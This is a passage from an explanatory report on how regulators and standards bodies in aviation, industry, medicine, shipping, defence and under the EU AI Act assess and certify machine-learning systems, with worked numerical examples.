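Another FAA-sponsored report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), from researchers at GE, addresses the highest assurance level, which ED-324 excludes. It uses "Overarching Properties", an approach that replaces a fixed list of objectives with an argument that the system has three general properties: its specified behaviour is what people need, it behaves as specified, and anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. This approach is much closer to an assurance case than to DO-178C.

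### The cruise-altitude adviser

Collins Aerospace's network for suggesting cruising altitudes, the Level D example from earlier, shows how the American route works in practice. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the function was not new and that the company wanted to test the certification path (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year.

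Collins began with a white paper covering the ODD, the network's structure, the training data, how the company had selected the data, the training tools and settings it had used, and the test results. The two sides recorded their agreement on how to show compliance in an approved issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the issue paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment.

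The agreement shows that a neural network can get through the existing American process at Level D, and it gives other applicants an idea of the evidence to prepare. But it covers a function chosen because little could go wrong. The pilot can ignore a poor altitude suggestion, and following one will probably just burn more fuel. The agreement does not show that the same evidence would be enough at Level C, or for a network whose output nobody checks.

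The adviser may also have been unusually easy to test. A conventional algorithm already did the same job, so Collins could presumably compare the network's answer with the algorithm's for any combination of inputs. Engineers can check the collision-warning system that Werner and colleagues studied in a similar way, because its networks compress a table of precalculated advice. The landing aid has no such reference, so its developers would have to measure the aircraft's true position for each test image, and no algorithm could give them the right answer for a runway they had never filmed. Approval of the altitude adviser is therefore weak evidence that regulators know how to assess networks that interpret camera images.

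### Standards first or applications first

EASA's approach would let the landing aid's maker read the objectives before spending money on data, and would hold a competitor with a similar product to the same objectives. If both regulators accepted a common standard, the maker could also prepare one set of evidence for both, as developers do with DO-178C. But EASA has few certified systems to learn from, so it may demand evidence that nobody can produce.

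The FAA avoids some of that danger by working from real projects. Wes Ryan, a former FAA certification specialist who chaired the panel, said that the agency wants industry to help teach the regulator in this way. But what the FAA learns depends on which projects companies propose. Companies have good reason to start with easy functions, and several agreements on those could leave the FAA knowing little about hard ones. Other applicants also have less guidance to follow, and the FAA acknowledges in its roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to market adoption.

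The two regulators differ less in practice than these descriptions suggest. EASA already handles early applications individually, through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that EASA expected its first formal approvals by the end of that year. The FAA lists industry standards among its guiding principles, and regulators take part in the committee writing ED-324. Some of the difference is legal. The AI Act led EASA to start writing rules, so it needs a standard to support them and worries that ED-324 will arrive too late, while the FAA can wait for it.

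The delay to ED-324 favours the American approach for now, since a company with a low-risk function can proceed without the standard. That advantage will probably shrink as more companies apply, because negotiating each case for a year would take up much of the FAA's time.

Manufacturers mainly want to avoid doing the work twice. The AIA, which represents American aerospace companies, wants regulators to recognise each other's safety findings and warns that moving too quickly could permanently split the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the existing safety agreement between the US and the EU. Their employers would save money if regulators took this advice, but others would benefit too. If EASA and the FAA assessed the same landing aid separately and then compared their verdicts, they would learn whether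 their differences affect the outcome.

### Evidence about the process or about the model

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a more basic objection to ED-324. It thinks that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on evaluating the model that goes into the aircraft. In technical meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and then provide evidence from the deployed system. They would apply to the landing aid roughly as follows:

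- **Precision** is how closely the network's estimates match the right answers in the development data, for example to within 0.8 metres on average.
- **Behaviour** is what the network outputs, both within its ODD and outside it. The maker would have to find out what the display shows if the camera is pointing at a motorway.
- **Expected error** is a statistical measure of the error in use, perhaps 1.1 metres on new landings.
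- **Level of confidence** is a statistical assessment of how good the network's output is. An error measured over 2,000 landings deserves more confidence than one measured over 20.
- **Sensitivity** is how much the output changes when the input changes. A speck of dirt on the lens should not move the estimate by 10 metres.
- **Data completeness** is whether the development data cover the full range of valid inputs, such as every permitted sun angle and runway surface.

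The best argument for the FAA's position is that passengers' safety depends on the network in the aircraft, and careful work can still produce a bad network. The study of DO-178B described earlier found no discernible difference in remaining faults between Level A and Level B software, which also suggests that extra process does not reliably improve safety. Ford, who has an interest in approvals being practical, likewise wants regulators to verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of the technology used.

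But tests of the model depend on records of the process. Nobody can tell from the landing aid's weights whether the test landings were also in the training data, and if they were, the 1.1-metre figure means little. The FAA's list also depends on such records, because it includes data completeness, which is a property of the data rather than the model. In the Collins case, the white paper covered the training procedure as well as the results.

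The FAA defines outputs within the ODD as "intended" and outputs outside it as "unintended", but a network can also go wrong inside its ODD for reasons nobody intended. If the landing aid had learned to find the centreline from tyre marks, it might fail on a newly resurfaced runway on a clear afternoon. An applicant who looked for unintended behaviour only outside the ODD would miss this, unless the error tests happened to include a new surface.

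The committee's draft also covers the model, requiring verification of the trained network and a check of the installed one. The committee's slides describe safety in ML as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The two sides would probably agree that they had no grounds to approve a landing aid that had perfect records but failed its sensitivity test.

A harder case is a network that stays within 3 metres on 10,000 new landings but comes from a supplier who kept no proper records of the training data. It would be hard to meet ED-324's data management objectives with such a network. It would have a better chance under the FAA's approach, although it would still be hard to show that the development data were complete.

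How much weight those 10,000 landings deserve depends on what the aircraft does with the estimate. By the 3/*r* rule from earlier, they support 95% confidence that the error exceeds 3 metres on fewer than about one landing in 3,300. That could be good enough for a display that the pilot checks against the view outside. For a system that lands the aircraft by itself, it falls short by a factor of many thousands, and the developer would need the kind of prior confidence that Bloomfield and Rushby doubt ML components can justify. At Levels A and B, neither the process evidence in ED-324 nor the FAA's six characteristics would yet make up that shortfall.

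## What can developers of industrial, medical, maritime and defence systems use?

Many makers of factory machinery and process plant use IEC 61508 or an industry standard based on it. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and its tables of techniques do not cover training a neural network.

ISO and IEC began to address this gap in 2024 with TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged as an Indian Standard, but the text sets no requirements. It acknowledges that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it.

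In an invented example, the manufacturer of a press that stamps metal sheets wants to add machine learning to it. A worker feeds the press by hand. A row of infrared beams in front of the press, called a light curtain, stops it when a hand breaks a beam.

### How TR 5469 sorts AI

Engineers who use TR 5469 assign a piece of AI a usage level based on what it does in relation to the safety function. They also assess how far existing standards can deal with the technology.

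| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the press |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system, which can act on its output automatically | A network spots a hand in camera images and stops the press |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system, but cannot trigger automatic decisions | A network tells a technician that one of the beams is weakening |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that acts automatically | A learning program chooses the settings of a conventional stop controller |
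| B2 | Helps to develop a function that does not act automatically | A learning program designs the technician's fault display |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network flashes a lamp when a hand drifts towards the beams |
| D | Sits outside the safety function, and isolation prevents any effect on it | A network counts finished parts on a separate computer |

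The network that stops the press is at Level A1. If the network fails to detect a hand and nothing else stops the press, the worker is injured.

A network that only advises could be at A2 or C, depending on its place in the system. The warning lamp is at Level C because it changes how often the light curtain has to act. If workers break the beams 50 times a year and the curtain fails on one in 1,000 of those occasions, the press fails to stop for a hand about once in 20 years. If the lamp cut the interruptions to ten a year, the press would fail to stop about once in 100 years. But if workers grew careless because they trusted the lamp, they might break the beams 200 times a year, and the press would fail to stop about once in five years. Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical. The manufacturer would therefore need to show that the curtain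 is good enough without the lamp, and that the lamp does not encourage carelessness.

The program that works offline is at Level B1. The finished press contains no network, so engineers can check the result by ordinary means. If a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the press takes 0.15 seconds to stop, the hand travels 30 centimetres before it stops, so engineers can reject a suggestion to mount the beams 25 centimetres from the die without knowing how the program arrived at it. A coding assistant that wrote the controller's software would also be at Level B1, but reviewing several thousand lines of code is much more work than checking one distance.

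The second question puts the technology into one of three classes:

- Class I technology can be developed and reviewed with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II technology goes beyond those standards, but engineers can identify extra methods that achieve the necessary safety properties.
- Class III technology also goes beyond them, and no known set of methods is sufficient.

One component can contain elements from different classes. For example, the C++ libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic can be Class I, since engineers can review them like any other code. The deep-learning model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III.

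Engineers can apply the familiar methods to Class I at every usage level. TR 5469 offers nothing for Class III except at Level D, where isolation makes the class irrelevant. It also assumes that a network at any level from A1 to C has stopped learning before it enters service, so the hand detector could not keep adjusting itself on the factory floor.

Class II is the difficult case because the table in TR 5469 calls for an "appropriate set of requirements" at every level from A1 to C, and developers work out what is appropriate from existing risk-reduction concepts, a literature review and some examples. Two manufacturers could put similar hand detectors in Class II and support them with very different evidence. A manufacturer also has a strong reason to prefer Class II, because it could not use a Class III detector as a safety function. The scheme is most useful for deciding where a network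 should go, before anyone has spent money on training it.

### Evidence for a Class II network

TR 5469 divides AI system development into three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from the data, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they need, such as robustness, then the methods for achieving them and the criteria for accepting the result. Egawa and Mariani's (2022) presentation on the draft, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, lists performance measures for pixels, images, image sequences and datasets.

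A network that outlines hands at the press might mark 95% of their pixels correctly and still leave out the fingertips, which reach the die first. A measure over a sequence of images, like the shuttle's misses per encounter, is closer to what the worker needs. One such measure is whether the alarm comes early enough for the press to stop.

The surrounding design can also make up for weaknesses in the network. Egawa and Mariani describe three patterns. In the back-up pattern, a conventional function takes over when a detection mechanism finds unsafe conditions, even if it can only stop the machine. In the supervision pattern, a separate function keeps the AI's actions within safe limits. If neither is possible, engineers can use several networks and combine their outputs, for example by majority vote.

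Voting helps much less if the networks make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three networks misses one hand in 1,000. If their misses are independent, at least two miss the same hand about three times in a million. But if a tenth of each network's misses involve hands that all three miss, perhaps because the worker is wearing grey gloves, the vote fails about once in 10,000 times, over 30 times as often. Egawa and Mariani therefore combine redundancy with diversity, suggesting different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and even kinds of AI. None of these guarantees independence, so the manufacturer would still have to measure how often the networks fail together.

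The simplest choice for the press is to keep the light curtain and put the network at Level C or D. This is harder for a mobile robot that has to steer around people, because its protective function depends on recognising them.

A manufacturer that buys such a function from a supplier also needs to know the assumptions behind it. Adler and Klaes propose modular assurance cases, in which the supplier guarantees a property under stated assumptions and the manufacturer shows that those assumptions hold. Their example is an infrared camera that detects workers. Detection relies on body heat being visible despite clothing, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. A certificate stating only that the camera detects people would omit this condition.

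### The successor and the new IEC 61508

ISO and IEC are preparing TS 22440, a three-part successor to TR 5469. Part 1 will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, developers should use Part 1 together with the functional safety standards for their product. Part 1 also covers using AI to verify safety functions, whereas the scope of TR 5469 mentions only using AI to design and develop them. Part 2 will give guidance on the same subjects, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI.

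Part 3, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. As with aviation's ED-324, developers may therefore have to interpret the requirements for a while without finished examples.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. The final vote on Part 1, the general requirements, closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). IEC gives the same date for Part 3, on software. The 61508 Association, an industry group that takes part in the revision, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

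The new edition uses the classes from TR 5469 to define which AI it covers. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the draft that IEC circulated in February 2025 applies IEC 61508 to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with the additional requirements in TS 22440. The draft provides no such route for Class III. Developers can still apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs a Class III network, but a SIL for the processor would not show whether the network recognises hands.

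If the final text keeps this wording, the press manufacturer will gain a recognised route for a Class II detector. IEC's list of changes describes the new AI material in Part 1 as a clarification of scope, with references to outside guidance, so most of the substance will have to come from TS 22440. If TS 22440 is late or vague, the new edition will help mainly with Class I software, which engineers could already review.

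Two changes to Part 3 of IEC 61508 will matter even to manufacturers that keep AI out of the finished machine. Part 3 will add requirements for offline support tools, which would be relevant to the program that chose the controller's settings. It will also require regression testing, which means checking that a change has not broken something that worked before.

### Medical devices

Developers can often improve software that reads medical scans as they collect more data. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally review a significant change to a medical device before the company can sell the changed version. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new application.

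The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software, finalised in December 2024, recommends that each plan describe the changes the company intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes should keep the device within its intended use.

Suppose a program flags possible bleeding in brain scans so that a radiologist looks at those scans first. The version the FDA reviewed found 372 of the 400 bleeds in a test set, or 93%. The company's plan allows it to retrain the program with images from new models of scanner. The retrained version must find at least 93% of the bleeds, both overall and in images from the new scanners, without raising more false alarms.

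If the retrained program finds 380 of the 400 bleeds and meets the other criteria, the company can release it under the plan. The separate limit for new scanners guards against a good average hiding poor results for one group, as happened with the shuttle and wheelchair users. If new scanners imaged 40 of the 400 bleeds, the program could find 380 overall but only 25 of those 40, or 63%.

The plan would not cover flagging brain tumours as well, because that would be a new intended use and tests on bleeds would not measure how well the device found tumours. The company would need a new application even if the same network could do both jobs.

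Unlike TR 5469, this arrangement lets the regulator examine numerical criteria before the company knows whether the update meets them. A company that chose its threshold after seeing the results could always find one that the new version passed. But the plan depends on good test data, and how much evidence from one version carries over to the next is still an unsolved problem.

### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for maritime autonomous surface ships. In June 2025 its Maritime Safety Committee set a timetable under which a voluntary code would come in May 2026 and a mandatory version would take effect on 1 January 2032. Until then, the code itself would not bind shipowners.

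The code sets goals for a ship's functions but does not prescribe the technology. A shipowner could use a conventional radar system or a neural network to keep lookout, as long as the ship could navigate safely. The code therefore permits learned functions, but it gives their developers no procedure for training or testing them.

The code relies heavily on an "operational envelope", which is close in meaning to an operational design domain. Suppose a cargo ship travels at 12 knots and its learned lookout needs to detect small boats 2 nautical miles away, ten minutes before the ship reaches them. If fog cuts visibility to half a nautical mile, the ship has two and a half minutes. The owner might therefore limit the envelope to visibility of at least 2 nautical miles and have the ship slow down or call a remote operator when conditions get worse. The owner would still need evidence that the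 lookout detects small boats inside the envelope, and that the ship can detect when it is leaving the envelope.

IMO's members have also agreed that an autonomous ship must have a human master, who need not be on board. This settles who is in charge, but a master ashore may depend on the same cameras and software as the ship. If they miss a fishing boat, the master may have no other way of seeing it.

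### Defence

The UK Ministry of Defence published the first part of Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. This part is an internal directive that the ministry's staff and the armed forces must follow, and it normally applies to suppliers through their contracts.

JSP 936 emphasises responsibility. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Project teams have to assess ethical as well as safety risks, and they need evidence from the system's whole life, including how they specified and tested it and how they will monitor it in use. A team with a driverless supply truck would have to identify who had accepted the risk of running it near soldiers on foot. A supplier's average detection rate would, on its own, be weak evidence for that person's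 decision.

British defence has also long required safety cases, under Defence Standard 00-056. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such cases for Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, more than three years before JSP 936 appeared. The templates show in more detail what the evidence for a learned component might look like. For a sensor that uses machine learning, the evidence comes from real and simulated trials and from how the developers built and checked the sensor.

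One template covers a safety monitor with three guards, for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the truck, these might stop the vehicle in heavier rain than the trials covered, after a lidar failure, or when the software orders a sharp turn at high speed. Another template, for changes to the system, calls for separate arguments that the agreed changes are adequate, that the team will implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is sound. The infrastructure is easy to overlook, but if it is faulty, a well-tested neural network might never reach half the trucks at a remote base.

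### One retrained network under four sets of guidance

The four approaches specify different things. The differences are clearest when each developer retrains a network and wants to put the new version into service.

| Guidance | What it mainly specifies | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 (press) | Process and technical methods | Retrain offline, then verify the new version again |
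| FDA change control plan (brain scans) | Change control | Show that the change is in the plan and meets its criteria |
| IMO code (ship) | Performance, as goals for the ship's functions | Show that the ship still meets the goals within its envelope |
| JSP 936 (supply truck) | Responsibility | Give the accountable people evidence that the risk is still acceptable |

None of the four sets a general figure for how often a network may miss a hand, a bleed, a boat or a soldier. The FDA's approach comes closest, because the company must propose figures for its own device and the regulator can reject them. Manufacturers in other industries could adopt this approach without waiting for a new standard. For example, before retraining, the press manufacturer could agree with an independent assessor on a test set that includes gloved hands and on the number of misses that would block the release.

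## What happened when EU law relied on standards that were not yet written?

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets requirements for AI systems across many industries and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Those standards did not exist when the Act became law. By the end of 2026 only one had taken legal effect, and the EU had postponed the requirements that the standards were meant to explain.

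These requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and controlling borders. Annex I lists existing product laws, and covers AI that is a product regulated by those laws or a safety component of one. The brain-scan program from the previous section would fall under Annex I if a company sold it in Europe as a medical device. Cars and aircraft are also in Annex I, but the EU puts AI requirements for them into each industry's own laws, as EASA is doing for aviation. The Act therefore has little direct effect on the campus shuttle or the landing aid.

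### The presumption of conformity

Since 1985 the EU has often limited its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the detail to harmonised standards. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the AI Act takes this model from product safety, unlike earlier EU laws on digital technology such as the data protection regulation.

One essential requirement is that a high-risk system achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Act does not specify whether finding 93% of bleeds is appropriate, or which scans the company should use to measure accuracy. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to fill such gaps. It assesses each standard they deliver and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

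From then on, authorities must presume that a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) meets the requirements if its system follows the standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity means that authorities have to prove otherwise. Suppose a national authority doubts that the brain-scan program is accurate enough. The company has to defend its test method and threshold if no standard has been cited, but if it followed a cited standard, the authority has to show that the program still falls short.

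The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", a phrase from the Act that the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* repeats. A company that follows a standard on keeping logs would therefore get no presumption about accuracy. Following standards also does not take a product out of the high-risk group, even if the company checks the product itself. The Commission rejected the contrary reading, which some companies had hoped for, in draft guidelines in May 2026, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains.

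### Complying without a standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider still has to meet the Act's requirements when no standards exist. The brain-scan company would work from the legal text. It would choose its own measures of accuracy, set thresholds, run the tests, and explain in its technical documentation why the results are appropriate. This is close to the direct argument about behaviour that Bloomfield and colleagues recommended in 2019, but the company would have to make it without knowing what an authority will accept.

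For most Annex III uses, the provider then checks its own compliance. Certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are an exception. If no harmonised standard or common specification is available for one of these systems, the provider must have it examined by a notified body, which is an assessor approved by a government.

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver standards that deal poorly with fundamental rights. Following them gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following standards. They are somewhat more binding than standards, because a provider that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

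The European Commission has not used this power. In February 2026, it told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning common specifications but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it preferred standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Commission may also have lacked the staff, since only about a dozen officials had reviewed the committee's drafts the year before, and writing rules takes more people than commenting on them. Guidance is quicker to produce but carries no presumption of conformity.

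### The missed deadlines

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, coordinate most European standards. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose experts apply through their national standards bodies. The Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. This gave the committee 23 months, and for the first year the Council and Parliament had not finished the text of the law. European standards take about six years on average, according to 2026 Commission figures reported in Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026).

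In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) records that the Commission updated its request in June and extended the deadline to August, and that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too.

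CEN and CENELEC then changed their procedure in autumn 2025, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade unions' confederation. Their technical board put unrelated new projects on hold and asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish the most delayed drafts. Normally a draft goes out for a public enquiry, in which national members vote and anyone can comment through them, and then to a second, formal vote. The board allowed the committee to skip the second vote and publish a standard after a positive result in the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC (2025) described this as exceptional and temporary, and said that the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of each standard.

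Legislators then postponed the law's deadlines. On 7 May 2026, the Council and Parliament agreed on an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. The duties for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Commission had told the Ombudsman in February that it was concerned about the delay to the standards, and that any alternative had to be ready before the duties applied. The amendment gives the missing standards as one reason for postponement. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the amendment's purpose as allowing time for standards and other support measures. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports that many governments were also behind in choosing the authorities and notified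 bodies that would apply the Act.

The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the remaining standards took the average six years from the 2023 request, they would arrive in May 2029, after both dates. The committee has taken shortcuts and should finish sooner, but the law could again take effect before its standards are ready.

### What JTC 21 had finished by late 2026

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official Luxembourg data sheet from July, lists the committee's main projects. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

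| Area requested | Standard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published, and cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 (quality and governance), prEN 18283 (bias) | In development |
| Record-keeping | prEN 18229-1 (logging) | In development |
| Information for users | prEN 18229-2 (transparency) | In development |
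| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 (computer vision) | In development |
| Robustness | No separate project in the July list | Not finished |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, to which different duties apply.

The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The brain-scan company can therefore gain a presumption that it has proper procedures for testing and handling complaints, but not yet that its program is accurate or its training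 data are good enough.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews the organisation uses to control its work with AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against the standard, and a certificate may appear to satisfy the Act's requirements.

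The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, because its idea of risk and its objective differ from the Act's. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If the brain-scan program misses a bleed, the relevant harm under the Act is the patient's injury, while a company's own risk register might list the event as a threat to a hospital contract. The two approaches overlap, since organisations following ISO/IEC 42001 are also expected to assess how their AI affects people, but the objectives they pursue under it need not include complying with the Act.

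Even a management standard written for the Act, such as EN 18286, cannot show that a product behaves safely. As with ISO/PAS 8800, two companies could hold the same certificate and sell products of very different quality. Both might test every release against a target their managers approved, but one company's program could find 93% of bleeds while the other's finds 70%, because its managers approved a target of 65%. An auditor who checks that each company follows its procedures could pass both.

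Good management still has some value as evidence. A well-managed company keeps reliable version records, and if it investigates complaints, it is more likely to notice a scanner on which the program performs badly. In an assurance case, the certificate could support secondary claims, but the main claim, about how many bleeds the program misses, would still need test results.

### What a presumption is worth as evidence

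A presumption of conformity settles who has to prove what. It may also be evidence of safety, depending on what the standard requires.

Suppose one standard required a program to find at least 372 bleeds in an independent test set of 400. A program that finds only 85% of bleeds would find 340 on average and almost never reach 372, so compliance would be good evidence that a program finds more than 85%. A second standard might require the company to choose a threshold, justify it and document the results. The 85% program could comply with this standard if the company chose a threshold of 80%. Authorities would have to presume conformity in both cases, but a hospital could learn much about the program from that presumption only under the first standard.

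The Commission's criteria for assessing standards somewhat favour the first kind. Its checklist calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for reproducible tests that show compliance objectively. But standards that must cover both brain scans and job applications are unlikely to contain a figure for missed bleeds. The Commission also prefers requirements on the product to requirements on the company. EN 18286 hardly fits that preference, although Article 17 makes the mismatch unavoidable.

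The criteria that the Commission describes in its reply to the Ombudsman test whether a standard matches the law and whether people can apply it consistently. None of them requires evidence that systems built to the standard cause less harm, so a standard could meet them all without being validated in the strong sense. Authorities can rebut a presumption of conformity, but they would need evidence about the product's behaviour, and the provider usually holds most of that evidence.

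### Private committees and fundamental rights

The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and critics object to leaving those rights to standards committees. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret them.

Suppose a program shortlists 30% of the qualified men who apply for a job and 24% of the qualified women. Engineers can agree on how to measure this gap and how many applicants they need to measure it reliably. Whether the gap amounts to discrimination is a legal and political question, which expertise in statistics does not qualify anyone to settle. Setting a permitted gap in a standard would in effect settle that question, because companies within the limit would gain the presumption of conformity.

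The European Commission (2025) conceded that including fundamental rights in a product-safety law might appear to be a new challenge. Its main defence is that the committee does not make the final decision. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard. The European Parliament or a member state can also formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

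These safeguards are real but limited. The Commission accepts that it may not dictate a standard's technical content, so beyond advising the committee it can only accept or reject the result. Rejecting a standard now would leave companies without one for even longer, which gives officials a reason to accept a mediocre text. It would be better for the committee to standardise the measurement and for legislators or courts to decide the permitted gap.

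### Industry's weight on the committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a breakdown of JTC 21's 143 members. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total, while civil society accounted for 9%.

The Commission answers with a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched two months later. In its results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may be compatible, because if the questionnaire classed consultants as independents, company employees would be only 54 of the 143, or 38%. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

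The Commission also argues that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are fair, and other groups hold some important positions. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and a trade union representative chairs the inclusiveness group.

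Attending meetings probably matters more than being a member. The EU gives ANEC, which represents consumers, an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, including those on AI. The trade unions' confederation gets €366,000. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with long procedures and their cost. Leaving the last drafts to small groups of experts who were already active favours those who could afford to take part.

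### Closed drafts and paid standards

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the participating organisations. Under their code of conduct, participants should also not reveal who said what, except in the official minutes or with consent. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes, officials replied that they did not hold them. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened her inquiry in September 2025.

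The law is clearer about finished standards than about drafts. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission takes this to cover only standards it has cited. It argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, replied in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, and asked what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

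On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman went further and asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies' work on AI becomes more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She addressed the request to the Commission because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit. An ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act, so the request's effect will depend on the Commission's response.

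She has a good case, particularly since the shortcuts of 2025. The right to comment during the enquiry is a weaker safeguard if the committee can publish first and deal with the comments in the next version. The Commission also objects that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI companies, whose knowledge the committee needs, but publishing the experts' affiliations would not exclude anybody.

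Engineers have their own reason to want the minutes. Rushby argued that every standard depends on a safety argument that committees usually do not record. If a finished accuracy standard required, say, 400 test scans, a company building an assurance case would want to know why the committee chose 400 and whether the reason holds for rare kinds of bleed.

Cost is another obstacle, because national bodies sell the standards. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would make certain standards cited in EU law free to read, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). It would also cut the average drafting time from six years to four and let companies use some interim results to show conformity before a standard is finished. Free access would help a small company or a patients' group check the standards behind a presumption of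 conformity. Using interim results is riskier, because the presumption could be based on text that the committee later corrects. Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

### Whether the delay weakened the law

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says that the postponement gives companies more time but does not change their underlying obligations. This is the usual reply to the suggestion that the postponement amounts to deregulation. Enforcing the duties in August 2026 would also have been difficult, because no standards had been cited and some governments still lacked the necessary authorities.

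For some systems, however, the delay may be permanent. The high-risk rules generally apply to a system already in service on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the original dates, the rules would have covered a job-screening program first sold in October 2027. Now the company may sell and support that version indefinitely without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If it retrains the program every few months, it may lose this exemption, depending on whether authorities count retraining as a significant change.

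## What are general-purpose models and software agents assessed against?

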